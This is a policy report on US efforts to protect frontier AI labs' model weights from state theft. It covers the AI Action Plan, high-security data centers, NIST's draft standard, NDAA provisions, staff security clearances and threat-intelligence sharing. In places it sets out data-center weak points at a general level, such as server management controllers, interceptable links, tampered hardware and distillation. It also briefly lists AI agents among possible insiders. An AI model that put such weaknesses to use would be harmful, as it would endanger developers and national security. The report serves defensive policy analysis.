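The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025, after reading comments from companies and others. The plan consists of "recommended policy actions", most of them addressed to named agencies. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that it does not formally bind agencies or private companies. A developer could not go to court to demand the help the plan describes.

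The president can still press his own appointees to follow his plan, so a recommendation of this kind has some force. Trump also signed three executive orders with the plan, and those do bind agencies. They covered federal purchases of "biased" models, permits for data centers, and exports of American AI, but not theft from developers. According to *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, a summary by another law firm, Akin, White House officials expected to carry out the plan's policies within six to twelve months, or by July 2026 at the latest.

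The plan comes closest to replying directly to the companies in a short passage headed "Protect Commercial and Government AI Innovations". According to the text reproduced in *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, it is essential for the government to address security risks to American AI companies, their talent, their intellectual property and their systems. The passage's one recommendation is that the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence agencies work with leading developers "to enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations" from hackers, insiders and other threats.

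The full passage creates no program, sets no deadline, and does not mention the clearances that both Anthropic and OpenAI had requested. The word "enable" leaves the work of defense to the companies. The administration went beyond the companies' public requests on one point, by naming insider threats.

Other parts of the plan addressed other requests. Anthropic had wanted foreign AI development to be a top intelligence priority, and the administration recommended that agencies "prioritize, collect, and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects" with national security implications. It also proposed a center for sharing information about AI security threats. To keep adversary countries' equipment and software out of AI data centers' power and telecommunications systems would bear on the risk of a compromised supplier, and the administration wanted this too. The plan partly addressed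 Anthropic's request for security standards for computing clusters, but in a passage about different facilities.

### Data centers for the government's secrets

The 2025 AI Action Plan has a section titled "Build High-Security Data Centers for Military and Intelligence Community Usage". The administration reasoned that AI is already well suited to processing raw intelligence and that agencies will probably use it with some of the government's most sensitive data, so the data centers running these models must withstand attacks by "the most determined and capable nation-state actors".

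The plan makes two recommendations toward this goal, neither of which is an instruction to build anything, despite the heading. The first is that the Pentagon, the Intelligence Community, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, should lead the writing of new technical standards for high-security AI data centers. They would work with industry and, where appropriate, with federally funded research and development centers, which are independent institutions that do long-term research for agencies (RAND runs several). The second is that agencies should make more use of classified computing environments that can handle large AI workloads.

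The plan's test is close to RAND's SL5 but worded more strictly, without the hedges in RAND's definition. The plan also gives no way to measure whether a building passes, so the standards would have to provide one.

The passage covers facilities where government agencies run models on secret data, but not those where companies train the models. Even if a developer installs a model in a facility that passes the test, the same or nearly the same weights remain on the developer's own servers, which handle customer requests over the internet. A foreign intelligence service could target those copies instead. The facility protects only what exists nowhere else: the classified data, the questions analysts ask, and anything a model has learned from training on secret material.

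So a company's own training cluster gains nothing directly, but it could gain indirectly. A developer could adopt the government's standard for its own buildings, and engineers who had already built to that standard would know how to do so again. Government buyers, especially the Pentagon, could also create demand for the special devices needed for SL5. RAND doubted that these devices would appear without such demand.

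The indirect route has limits because the two kinds of data center are used differently. An intelligence agency can give a small number of cleared people access to a finished model over a closed network. A developer's researchers constantly run new code on the training cluster, and the finished model has to reach the public. Some measures, such as shielded rooms and checked hardware, would transfer easily, but a developer could adopt complete isolation only by accepting much slower research.

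### What such a building needs

A state attacker has more ways in than an ordinary thief, so the requirements begin outside the computers. Guards, fences and controlled entrances keep people away from the machines. The site also has to survive an attack intended to shut it down. According to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*, Iranian drone strikes in early 2026 knocked out power to Amazon data centers in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Attackers can also reach the digital controls for power and cooling. According to *Data Center Security* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's advice to data center developers, adversaries find American data centers attractive partly because those controls can be manipulated, and partly because the buildings contain sensitive data and export-controlled chips. WilmerHale added that US agencies warn of state-sponsored hackers gaining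 access to critical infrastructure networks for later use.

Shielding deals with the electrical and radio signals that leak from working computers. Metal enclosures, cable filters and distance from the fence all reduce the risk. ICD 705, the Intelligence Community's directive on building rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets, covers these leaks. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compared existing data center standards and found that they rarely recommend enough shielding outside classified settings.

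Network isolation means that the machines holding the weights have no connection to the internet, but a data center has several networks, and an operator can cut one while leaving another open. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft that NIST published in July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) drew attention to the baseboard management controller, a small separate processor on each server that lets administrators restart or repair the machine remotely. It works independently of the server's operating system. An intruder who takes control of it can change how the server starts up and plant malicious code that may survive a complete reinstallation of the software. The management network therefore needs as much protection as the one that carries the model.

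Training one model across several sites creates another security risk because the sites have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Microsoft connects some of its data centers with dedicated fiber-optic cable for this purpose. Guo and Tomlinson warned that attackers can intercept the traffic on such links.

Both people and hardware need vetting. Staff at a military or intelligence site would normally hold clearances, which most employees of AI companies lack. The hardware comes from all over the world, and Guo and Tomlinson named nation-states among those who tamper with servers, chips and networking gear before delivery. They also reported that hardware in modern AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly. Each repair can bring a technician and a new part into the building, so vetting has to be ongoing. They also listed AI agents as possible insiders.

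A government agency that controls a whole data center doesn't have to share its chips with outside customers, which avoids one security risk of commercial clouds. Cloud providers rent the same machines to many customers, and if a provider fails to clear a chip's memory after one job, the next customer may be able to read what remains.

### Does anyone know how to build one?

One objection to the plan is that no one yet knows how to pass the test it sets. This rests mainly on RAND's 2024 estimate that the technology missing for SL5 might take about five years to develop. On that estimate, a facility that met the test could not open before about 2029. The passage on high-security data centers recommends standards and wider use of classified computing, but no research to develop the missing technology.

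NIST's own draft supports the objection to some extent. Guo and Tomlinson wrote that the scale and speed of AI data centers pose "tremendous challenges" for monitoring and for detecting unusual activity as it happens. They added that the ecosystem around AI chips often lacks sufficient monitoring, and cited research in which attackers corrupted a model by disturbing a graphics chip's memory. The White House conceded something similar in its June 2026 memorandum, which lists joint security research "that the private sector cannot undertake alone" as a possible form of cooperation with companies.

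The objection is weaker for a closed government facility, which does not have to solve RAND's hardest problem, letting a model serve the public over the internet while keeping its weights out of reach. Agencies have run classified computers for decades. According to the White House fact sheet, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks. The plan's second recommendation, on classified computing, was therefore moving forward without any breakthrough.

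If "resistant" means as safe as the best existing classified sites, agencies can begin with methods they already have. If it means that China's or Russia's best operation would fail, the critics are right, and the breaches at the NSA and the CIA make it unclear whether any classified site has ever met that standard.

The Foundation for American Innovation recommended starting before the research is done, by taking a proven baseline, such as the strictest of NIST's existing sets of security controls, and documenting where AI chips and management networks need something different. Builders would soon have a usable document, though it would be closer to good current practice than to the Action Plan's test.

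### The standard so far

About a year after the plan appeared, on July 22 and 23, 2026, NIST held a workshop on the security of AI data centers with CAISI and the Pentagon's high-performance computing program. The agenda from NIST (2026) lists an official from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence as giving the opening remarks. Bennett Tomlinson of CAISI presented a framework for an AI data center security standard. Jair Aguirre of RAND presented a standard for SL3, two levels below SL5, which is RAND's top level and the one the plan's test resembles. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force presented SL5 as an "overlay", a set of additions and changes to an existing catalog of controls. Her colleague Luis Cosio presented a similar adaptation of ICD 705, the intelligence agencies' building rules, for frontier AI data centers, which suggests that the rules do not fit such places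 as they stand.

Speakers came from companies including Amazon's cloud business, Cisco, Qualcomm, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the security company CrowdStrike. No frontier developer is listed on the agenda as a speaker or session chair, although Anthropic had asked for standards of this kind 16 months earlier. The developers' staff may have attended, and the developers may have contributed in other ways.

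The draft by Guo and Tomlinson followed on July 27, with comments due by September 25. They cited the Action Plan's call for standards as part of the background. The draft analyzes threats and makes what they call basic recommendations, and they described it as groundwork for later guidelines. The law firm Wiley overstated this in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) when it told clients that the draft "implements" the Action Plan's call. No final version appears to have followed by early December 2026.

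It also leaves out much of what sets a high-security data center apart. Guo and Tomlinson covered only the computing environment: access, management, computation and data storage. They left the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a separate effort. State attackers have an advantage over criminals in these areas.

The plan had asked for standards for military and intelligence data centers, but NIST's draft does not govern those data centers by itself. NIST's standards and guidelines apply to national security systems, roughly the computers that handle military and intelligence work, only if the officials in charge of those systems expressly approve. Any private company may use the draft voluntarily. Guo and Tomlinson wrote about data centers that train models as well as those that run them. They listed insider theft and distillation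 among the dangers, and expected whoever hosts a model to try to detect distillation.

The document produced so far fits a company's training cluster better than the military and intelligence data centers in the plan's heading. It still lacks the difficult parts of the instructions a developer would need to stop a foreign intelligence service. If the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have written a companion standard for their own sites, it may well be classified.

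### A roadmap, and an offer of partnership

Trump's June 2026 memorandum comes closest to ordering construction of the high-security data centers. Unlike the Action Plan, it directs agencies to act. It gave the White House science adviser and budget director 90 days, until September 3, to produce a roadmap for giving national security agencies enough advanced computing power, working with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence director and the NSA. The roadmap "should include" the commissioning of AI computing facilities with appropriately high security, and a range for testing AI in national security uses.

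The White House fact sheet describes this as "driving the buildout" of high-security computing facilities, but Trump only asked for a roadmap and made its contents depend on money from Congress. Neither the memorandum nor the plan's passage on data centers names a site, a builder or a sum. Trump did not order officials to publish the roadmap, so they could have finished it on time without the public seeing it.

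The high-security data centers are separate from other government projects that involve data centers or AI. The Action Plan also recommended opening federal land to data centers, but the purpose was to speed up construction, and being on federal land does not make a commercial data center high-security. Congress also expects data centers on military bases. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the Pentagon must consider energy and usage requirements when it plans them, a rule that concerns electricity more than espionage. The Department of Energy's part in the June memorandum is mainly its Genesis Mission, a program for applying AI to science, which Trump told the department to extend to national security work with the help of private companies.

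The next paragraph of the memorandum matters more to the companies. Trump gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence director and the NSA 120 days, until October 3, to develop partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the country's most advanced AI. Agencies may share threat intelligence, run joint exercises in attacking AI systems, help vet personnel, support research, strengthen the physical and digital security of data centers, and provide the kind of technical support that defense contractors get. The Next Web connected the partnerships to distillation, which the memorandum mentions by name. In April the White House had accused Chinese laboratories of sending millions of queries to American models to copy their abilities.

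This offer is much more specific than the Action Plan's single recommendation, and in places it is wider than anything the companies had publicly requested. It includes help with vetting and perhaps test attacks on a company's systems, although "AI red-team exercises" may well mean attempts to make a model misbehave rather than attempts to break into the network. It also covers data centers in general, so a company's commercial training cluster could benefit. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, summarized the directive as telling agencies to guard frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. The directive is a little weaker than that, because agencies must develop partnerships but every form of help is listed after the words "may include", and a company can decline.

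Some of Biden's instructions have no counterpart in the new public text. Trump told intelligence agencies to prioritize foreign AI technologies, which helps Washington learn what rivals can do. Biden had also wanted intelligence priorities changed to improve detection of foreign operations against American developers, and he had ordered the list of weak points in the supply chain. Trump's memorandum calls for a classified annex, which may cover either subject.

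### The NSA's "AI security playbook"

Congress came closer than the White House to asking what government help at SL5 would involve. On June 11, 2025, six weeks before the Action Plan, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House introduced the U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025). Under the bill, the NSA would write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending advanced AI from theft. The bill covered AI that would pose a grave threat to national security in the wrong hands, and it addressed threats including the theft of weights and core research insights and copying through public interfaces.

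Two of the bill's provisions went further, and would have required the NSA to identify which levels of security, if any, needed substantial government involvement in developing or overseeing the most advanced AI, and to describe how the government would be involved. The description would have had to cover a hypothetical project to build such systems in a highly secure government environment, with vetted staff, clearances, access controls and measures against espionage. The sponsors added that the first provision did not authorize any regulation. The bill would also have required the NSA to work with a federally funded research center that had studied how to protect models from states, a description that fits RAND.

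The idea was then added to the yearly intelligence authorization bill, which sets rules for the intelligence agencies. In September 2025 ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, compared one paragraph of the bill to a security officer's checklist that included model weights and insider threats. Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill in November, FedScoop reported. By then the language had softened. The summary in AGORA's *S3202 Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) refers to "AI security guidance", though it still includes progress reports to Congress.

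The version that became law on December 18, 2025, was even shorter. Its text is in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025). The NDAA, or National Defense Authorization Act, is the yearly defense policy law, and in 2025 it also included the intelligence provisions.

| | House bill, June 2025 | Section 6601, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA must write | An "AI Security Playbook" | "Security guidance" |
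| Attackers | States and other well-resourced groups | States |
| Danger | Theft | Theft and sabotage |
| Government's own role | Which security levels need government involvement, and how a secure government project might work | Not mentioned |
| Contact with developers | Required, with interviews and site visits | Voluntary |
| Deadlines | Progress report after 90 days, final report after 270 | None |
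| Form | A public version, perhaps with a classified annex | Unclassified or classified, as the director sees fit |

The enacted section keeps the practical requirements. The NSA must identify weaknesses specific to advanced AI, work out which parts of the supply chain would help a rival most, and set out ways to prevent, detect and recover from attacks. It may share the results with companies and lend computing resources to outside partners for this work. Congress dropped the part that would have told the public which kinds of government help a developer would need against the most capable states, a question RAND had left vague. Developers may not have minded, since a study of a government-run AI project could easily have been used to argue for one.

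The law sets no deadline and lets the NSA choose who sees the guidance, so the agency could already have issued it to some companies without the public knowing. In October 2026 the NSA (2026) and NIST's center, which the administration had renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, joined others in publishing advice on preparing for and managing incidents involving AI. Incident response is only one part of what section 6601 requires.

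### Rules that come with Pentagon contracts

The same defense law contains a measure that could do more to protect model weights than the playbook's successor, because it can bind companies. The Secretary of Defense must develop a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, starting with the most capable systems, and write it into purchasing rules. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), contractors under the strictest requirements would have to provide protection similar to that of national security systems. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that the Pentagon is to add the framework to its existing cybersecurity certification program for contractors. A separate section, summarized in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for its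 own AI systems.

In March 2025 Anthropic suggested that federal buyers set security requirements, and Section 1513 does this for one very large buyer, the Pentagon. How much it protects depends on how its definition of "covered" technology is read. The definition includes an AI system that the Pentagon acquires and all associated components of its development, among them source code, model weights, training data and details of the methods used. A developer that sells the Pentagon a model keeps the original weights on its own machines. On a broad reading, the rules would apply to those weights and therefore to the company's commercial cluster, which the Action Plan's data center passage does not cover. On a narrow reading, the developer would have to protect only the copy it supplies.

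Congress wanted requirements in proportion to the harm that theft would cause, which favors strong protection for the original weights. But it also told the Pentagon to tailor the rules narrowly and to weigh the downsides of slowing AI development. The law required the Pentagon to send Congress a status report by June 16, 2026, but set no deadline for the framework itself. However the Pentagon interprets the rules, they would not cover a developer that sells nothing to it, directly or through another contractor.

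## Have company staff been cleared to see government secrets?

Government contracts largely determine which employees of AI developers may read secret information. Anthropic and OpenAI both employ people with security clearances, but every publicly known clearance was tied to government work. No public document appears to show an agency clearing anyone so that a developer could defend its own models.

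### How a private employee gets a clearance

An engineer cannot apply for a security clearance on her own, and a request from her employer does not guarantee one. The government decides separately whether the company may handle classified information, whether the person may, and whether that person may see a particular piece of it. The Steady State and Cash (2026) distinguished these decisions in *A Security Clearance, a CEO, and Unanswered Questions*, after CBS News reported that Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, still held a clearance. Steven Cash, a former CIA lawyer, runs The Steady State, a nonprofit.

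A company is normally cleared before its staff. A government agency, or a contractor that already has a facility clearance, must sponsor the company and identify a legitimate need. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) then checks whether the company needs access to secrets "in the performance of a classified contract", according to the *FCL and FOCI Briefing* (2025). Winning a contract creates such a need, and sometimes bidding for one is enough, according to Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's guide. A form attached to the contract specifies the clearance level. Lack of an obvious need is among the most common reasons sponsorships are rejected, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a jobs site.

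DCSA also examines the company's owners, managers and security procedures. The company must name a senior manager who is accountable for security, a facility security officer who runs the program, and an official responsible for insider threats. All three need personal clearances, but other executives and directors may instead agree to have no access to classified information. A cleared company needs separate approval to keep classified documents in its offices. Until it has that approval, its cleared staff must read them at a government building or another approved site.

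The company can then put forward individual employees, but only those who have accepted a written job offer and will need access to secrets for the job, according to DCSA's *FAQs*. Investigators look into the person's past, and a government adjudicator decides whether to grant a clearance. A cleared person still needs a specific reason to see each secret. An older official guide, *Frequently Asked Questions about the Industrial Personnel Security Clearance Process*, adds that a clearance generally lasts only while the person works for a cleared contractor and can expect to need access. It also tells security officers to avoid requesting too many clearances.

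### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs reported DCSA's latest times for new applicants from private industry, in days:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 | 20 |
| Investigation | 59 | 97 |
| Decision | 117 | 126 |
| Total | 197 | 243 |

The total waits had grown to 156 and 227 days in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, which ended in December 2025, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). The earlier figures covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases.

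Some official figures look much better because they cover only the investigation and leave out the decision, which is now the longest stage. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees clearance reform, reported in its *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* that investigations in early 2026 took 44 days for Secret and 57 for Top Secret, the fastest in more than a decade. Jones, in *DCSA Processing Times*, counted five official ways of timing clearances and found that the council had changed one quarter's figure for Secret clearances from 104 days to 92 without mentioning it. The GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, has also found inaccurate and incomplete statistics, including a calculation error at DCSA. Six to eight months is a fair but rough estimate for an industry applicant.

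Nobody publishes an average for facility clearances, and DCSA declines to give one because cases vary so much. Anthropic's took 18 months.

### Why AI companies fit the system badly

The clearance system exists for companies that do secret work for the government. The warnings that Anthropic asked for in March 2025 involve no purchase, so a sponsor has no contract to cite. A developer can solve this by selling something to the Pentagon or an intelligence agency, but then its access to warnings depends on its sales. A company that refuses military work might have no sponsor, even if its models are just as attractive to thieves.

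The Department of Homeland Security has long sponsored clearances for people who protect critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies, without requiring a contract. The program is the obvious model for AI developers, and perhaps some could already qualify through their data centers or cloud services. No developer appears to have said publicly that its staff got clearances this way.

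Citizenship is a harder problem for laboratories that recruit worldwide, because only US citizens can get clearances, with narrow exceptions. Even Anthropic's *Personnel Security Management Specialist*, an advertisement for a job requiring an active Top Secret clearance, includes the company's standard notice that it sponsors visas. In its 2026 court case with Anthropic, described below, the government argued that employing foreign nationals made the company a security risk. According to AIChief's *Pentagon & Anthropic Nearly Aligned, Court Filing Reveals*, Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public sector business, responded in a sworn statement that the company's staff go through US clearance vetting. He added that, to his knowledge, no other AI company had used cleared staff to build models for classified systems. His statement addresses the concern about models sold to agencies, but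 presumably not the concern about the many employees without clearances.

Export controls imposed in June 2026 gave some idea of how a citizens-only rule would affect a developer, though they had nothing to do with clearances. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to release two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including one inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Those employees went more than two weeks without access to the company's best models before the department lifted the controls on June 30.

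Foreign investment does not necessarily prevent a company from getting a facility clearance. A company is ineligible if foreign owners could dominate its management in a way that harms classified work, according to *Companies in Mitigation Process*, a 2020 official page. But officials consider how much influence an investor has, and they can accept a remedy, such as limits on its voting rights. Several developers have large foreign investors, including Japan's SoftBank in OpenAI and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund in Anthropic, and Anthropic received its clearance.

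### One engineer and one warning

Suppose the NSA learns that a foreign intelligence service has entered a developer's network through a flaw in its remote-access software. The agency classifies the report as Secret because the wording would reveal how the agency found out. An engineer who defends the network could fix the flaw in an afternoon if she read the report.

An employee who protects an AI company's commercial network cannot get a clearance by the ordinary route if the company has no facility clearance. If the company has one through a Pentagon contract that she does not work on, it must still show that her duties require access to secrets, perhaps by giving her some of the contract work. If she is a citizen of India, she is ineligible, however good her record.

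An American employee of an AI company waits about 197 days for a security clearance. The NSA must also agree that the employee needs the particular report, which must be read in an approved room. RAND found that the most capable intruders usually stay hidden for years, so a warning might still be useful after that wait, though the model weights could have been stolen long before.

A cleared employee cannot use most of the classified information she knows when she is back at her desk. She may not type a classified internet address into the company's ordinary monitoring system, or tell an uncleared colleague why remote-access software must be removed from every machine that night.

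Agencies can shorten the wait for clearance. DCSA may grant an interim clearance after its first checks, and other agencies can give short-term access for a particular purpose. In 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives so that it could brief them on attacks against online banking. These measures give company staff access sooner, but staff still can't share the secrets with colleagues who lack clearance.

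A declassified summary works better for her. The NSA removes whatever would reveal its source and sends the company the name of the software and the addresses to block, which any employee can use, including foreign nationals. The agency has to do the rewriting and risk alerting the attackers that someone is watching them. The engineer doesn't see the evidence she would need to judge how seriously to take the warning.

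A cloud provider or security firm with cleared staff could also look for the intrusion on the developer's behalf, if it already has access to the right systems. It would still need the agency's permission before doing anything that might expose the secret.

A clearance is therefore more useful for slower work than for an emergency like this one. For example, a security chief could read about how a particular intelligence service recruits insiders before deciding what to protect first.

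### Who has a clearance

Anthropic's clearance program is the best documented, mainly because the company sued the government. In February 2026 the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to drop two limits on military use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the government's treatment of the company unlawful. The court's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions that DCSA had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, which the judge described as enabling it "to support classified national security projects". Anthropic wrote in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that the government had consistently given its staff the clearances they needed "to perform classified work".

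This work is mostly Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), written answers to a House committee from Anthropic's head of policy, says the models are in use at all 18 intelligence agencies. By December 2024, Anthropic was advertising for a facility security officer, whose duties included helping design secure rooms to the intelligence agencies' standard. The program was apparently still small in 2026, since the specialist in the later advertisement would be only the industrial security team's second hire. The advertised duties all concern contracts: adding and removing staff, and dealing with the agencies that sponsor them.

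In 2024, according to the complaint, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment. Such tests look for dangerous abilities, so this work was closer to the company's requests about misuse than an ordinary sale would be, but it was not help against theft.

As far as the record shows, OpenAI's staff clearances were also tied to government work. On February 28, 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* reported that the company would put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* promised cleared engineers to help the government, with "cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". Besides serving the customer, clearance lets these researchers follow how a model behaves in places the public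 cannot see. But their role is to protect against misuse or failure of the model, and the agreement does not mention defending OpenAI's own network.

An undated OpenAI job advertisement, *Personnel Security Specialist*, describes the clearance team as one that "enables OpenAI's classified and national security work". The person hired would manage a "high-volume" queue and help cut backlogs, which suggests that many staff have clearances or are waiting for them, though OpenAI gave no number.

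Less is public about the others, and Meta is the hardest to judge. Google also has a classified agreement with the Pentagon, but MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* noted that nobody had published its full text. Google and Microsoft sell cloud services for classified data, and SpaceX, which bought xAI in 2026, launches spy satellites. All three must have some cleared employees, but it is unclear whether these include the people guarding model weights.

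The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no agency has cleared staff for a developer's own defense, because an agency would have little reason to announce it and the company might not be allowed to. Clearances that come with contracts can also help a company protect itself. They let officials give classified warnings to cleared staff in an approved room, and a facility clearance requires the company to run an insider threat program.

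### Did anyone speed things up for AI companies?

There is no public evidence that an agency has cleared company staff to see government secrets. The AI Action Plan's passage on protecting developers does not mention clearances, and Trump's June 2026 memorandum made help with vetting optional.

Other policies have probably increased demand for clearances. An executive order of June 2, 2026, calls for a classified process that companies may use to measure their models' hacking abilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Companies will presumably need cleared staff to understand their results in detail.

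DCSA has tried to speed up clearances for everyone. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, reported that the agency was using AI for many small decisions and passing the results to a human. Despite the headline's claim, the agency's own figures show industry applicants waiting longer than at the end of 2025.

Anthropic's 18-month vetting does not show special treatment either. The judge mentioned the clearance just before describing events of June 2025, so most of the vetting probably took place before the company's March 2025 letter asking for faster clearances. An agency could still have moved a few engineers up the queue without affecting the averages noticeably.

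### What a clearance costs

Cleared employees sign a lifelong promise not to disclose classified information. Those with access to the most sensitive intelligence must also submit writing on related subjects for government review before publishing it. Formally, these rules cover only secrets and not a researcher's ordinary work, but that distinction is harder to apply when someone's classified and unclassified work address the same problem. An engineer who reads a secret report on how spies steal model weights and later writes a paper on protecting them has to remember which ideas came from the report.

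A government-wide rule requires cleared employees to report foreign trips and foreign contacts, and the Anthropic specialist would collect those reports. At a company with many foreign staff, the reports could include ordinary friendships at work.

In principle a company can hire someone without a clearance, because vetting starts only after the person accepts the job. But a company that cannot wait eight months will look for people who already have a clearance, and both companies' advertisements for clearance specialists require one. Most people with clearances come from the government, the military or defense contractors. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* argues for vetting foreign researchers instead of excluding them, which would let a developer check the people it most wants to keep. But this vetting alone would not allow them to read American secrets.

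Clearances also give the government leverage over a company, since only officials can grant or revoke them. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon offers some reassurance. DCSA had cleared the company while its limits on military use were in force, and on March 9, ten days after the president told agencies to drop its products, Anthropic wrote that its staff still held their clearances. The Steady State and Cash worry instead that officials might bend the rules for a favored executive. Cash suggested that Congress ask, in a closed session if necessary, which agency sponsored Huang and why he needed access.

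The best reply to most of these complaints is that a developer can get clearances for a few dozen people and leave everyone else alone. That reply would no longer hold in any field where the government made clearances compulsory. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Reuters report that the NSA is considering this for AI work on cryptography.

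## Has government threat intelligence reached the companies?

Some government intelligence has reached frontier developers, but the clearest public example is an advisory that anyone can download. In that advisory, published in September 2026, three agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Months earlier, developers had publicly accused at least three of those companies. The AI information center that the White House proposed in July 2025 does not appear to have opened. Company staff with clearances may have received classified warnings, though no agency or developer seems to have described one in public.

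### How a sharing center works

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) lets companies learn from attacks on their competitors. Water, finance and healthcare have one each, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The financial industry's center, FS-ISAC, dates from 1999 and is among the oldest.

Suppose a bank discovers that someone has emailed its staff a file that installs spying software. Its security team records details that would help another bank recognize the same attack, such as the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the file, and the internet address to which the software sends what it collects. US law calls such details cyber threat indicators. They can describe security vulnerabilities and attackers' tools, according to Treasury OIG's *Audit of the Department of the Treasury's Cybersecurity Information Sharing*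 (2026), a review by the department's inspector general. The team leaves out customers' names and other private information, then sends the rest to the center.

The bank can ask the center to withhold its name. Analysts at the center check whether other members have seen the same thing, add what they know, and mark the warning with a color code that limits how far recipients may share it. Red restricts it to direct recipients, and "clear" allows publication. Other banks' computers can automatically load the suspicious addresses and start blocking them within minutes, while a written analysis takes longer.

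Government warnings enter the same system once an agency has removed the secret information. For example, WaterISAC, the water industry's center, posted a summary of the September 2026 advisory under the "clear" label two days after its release (*China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). That is quick enough for a general notice to water utilities, but a developer with an intruder in its network would need to hear much sooner.

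A center for frontier developers would have trouble keeping its members anonymous. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so an unsigned report could come from almost any of them. If the developers' center had only six members, rivals could often guess which one wrote a report, and details of an attack on a training cluster might reveal something about the cluster.

### What a classified channel adds

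The electricity industry can use secret intelligence without showing it to most of the people it protects. Its ISAC manages a program called CRISP, which the Department of Energy supports. Participating utilities place sensors where their networks meet the internet, and the sensors send traffic records to one of the department's laboratories, where analysts compare them with intelligence that includes classified reports. If a utility's computer keeps contacting a server that U.S. intelligence agencies have linked to a foreign intelligence service, the analysts can alert the utility without explaining how they know.

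The government does the comparison, so the utility's engineers can benefit without security clearances. That would suit an AI developer with many foreign staff. But the developer would have to give a government laboratory records of who connects to its systems, including customers in other countries. No developer appears to have announced such an arrangement.

Agencies can also use a classified channel to share warnings that go beyond a list of addresses. An agency might know which foreign intelligence service is interested in a company, what it wants, and which employees it plans to approach. Only cleared staff can be briefed on this in full, and the known clearances at developers came with government contracts.

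### What existed before the companies asked

The NSA set up an AI Security Center in September 2023, inside the part of the agency that works with defense contractors. In April 2024 it joined CISA, the FBI and agencies from the other Five Eyes countries in publishing advice on using AI systems securely. They wrote it mainly for organizations that run AI built by someone else, rather than for frontier developers.

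CISA already planned responses to attacks with private companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). On January 14, 2025, seven weeks before Anthropic sent the White House its letter, CISA (2025) released a playbook for the group's work on AI. It gave companies a voluntary process for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and explained how the information would be protected and used. So an unclassified channel roughly like the one Anthropic requested already existed on paper. But the playbook covered what companies could tell CISA and each other, and Anthropic also wanted to hear what the intelligence agencies knew.

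The FBI's contacts were less formal. Its field offices have staff who deal with businesses, and in October 2023 its director hosted the heads of the Five Eyes security services in Palo Alto, where they warned technology companies about Chinese theft. But earlier that year, OpenAI's executives had decided not to tell the FBI about the hacker in the company's messaging system, which suggests that reporting hacks to the bureau was not yet routine.

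### The AI center in the Action Plan

The 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, reported that the administration gave the task to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Homeland Security was to lead.

The administration intended the center mainly for critical infrastructure operators, though it sounds like a response to Anthropic, which had compared the channels it wanted to ISACs. *Cyber and National Security Implications of America's AI Action Plan* (2025), from the think tank R Street Institute, describes the purpose as improving visibility into AI-related cyber threats across critical infrastructure sectors. That would mainly help hospitals, banks and utilities that use AI or face attackers who do. Developers could have shared what they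 knew about such attackers and might have learned something in return, but the center's main purpose was not to protect model weights from spies.

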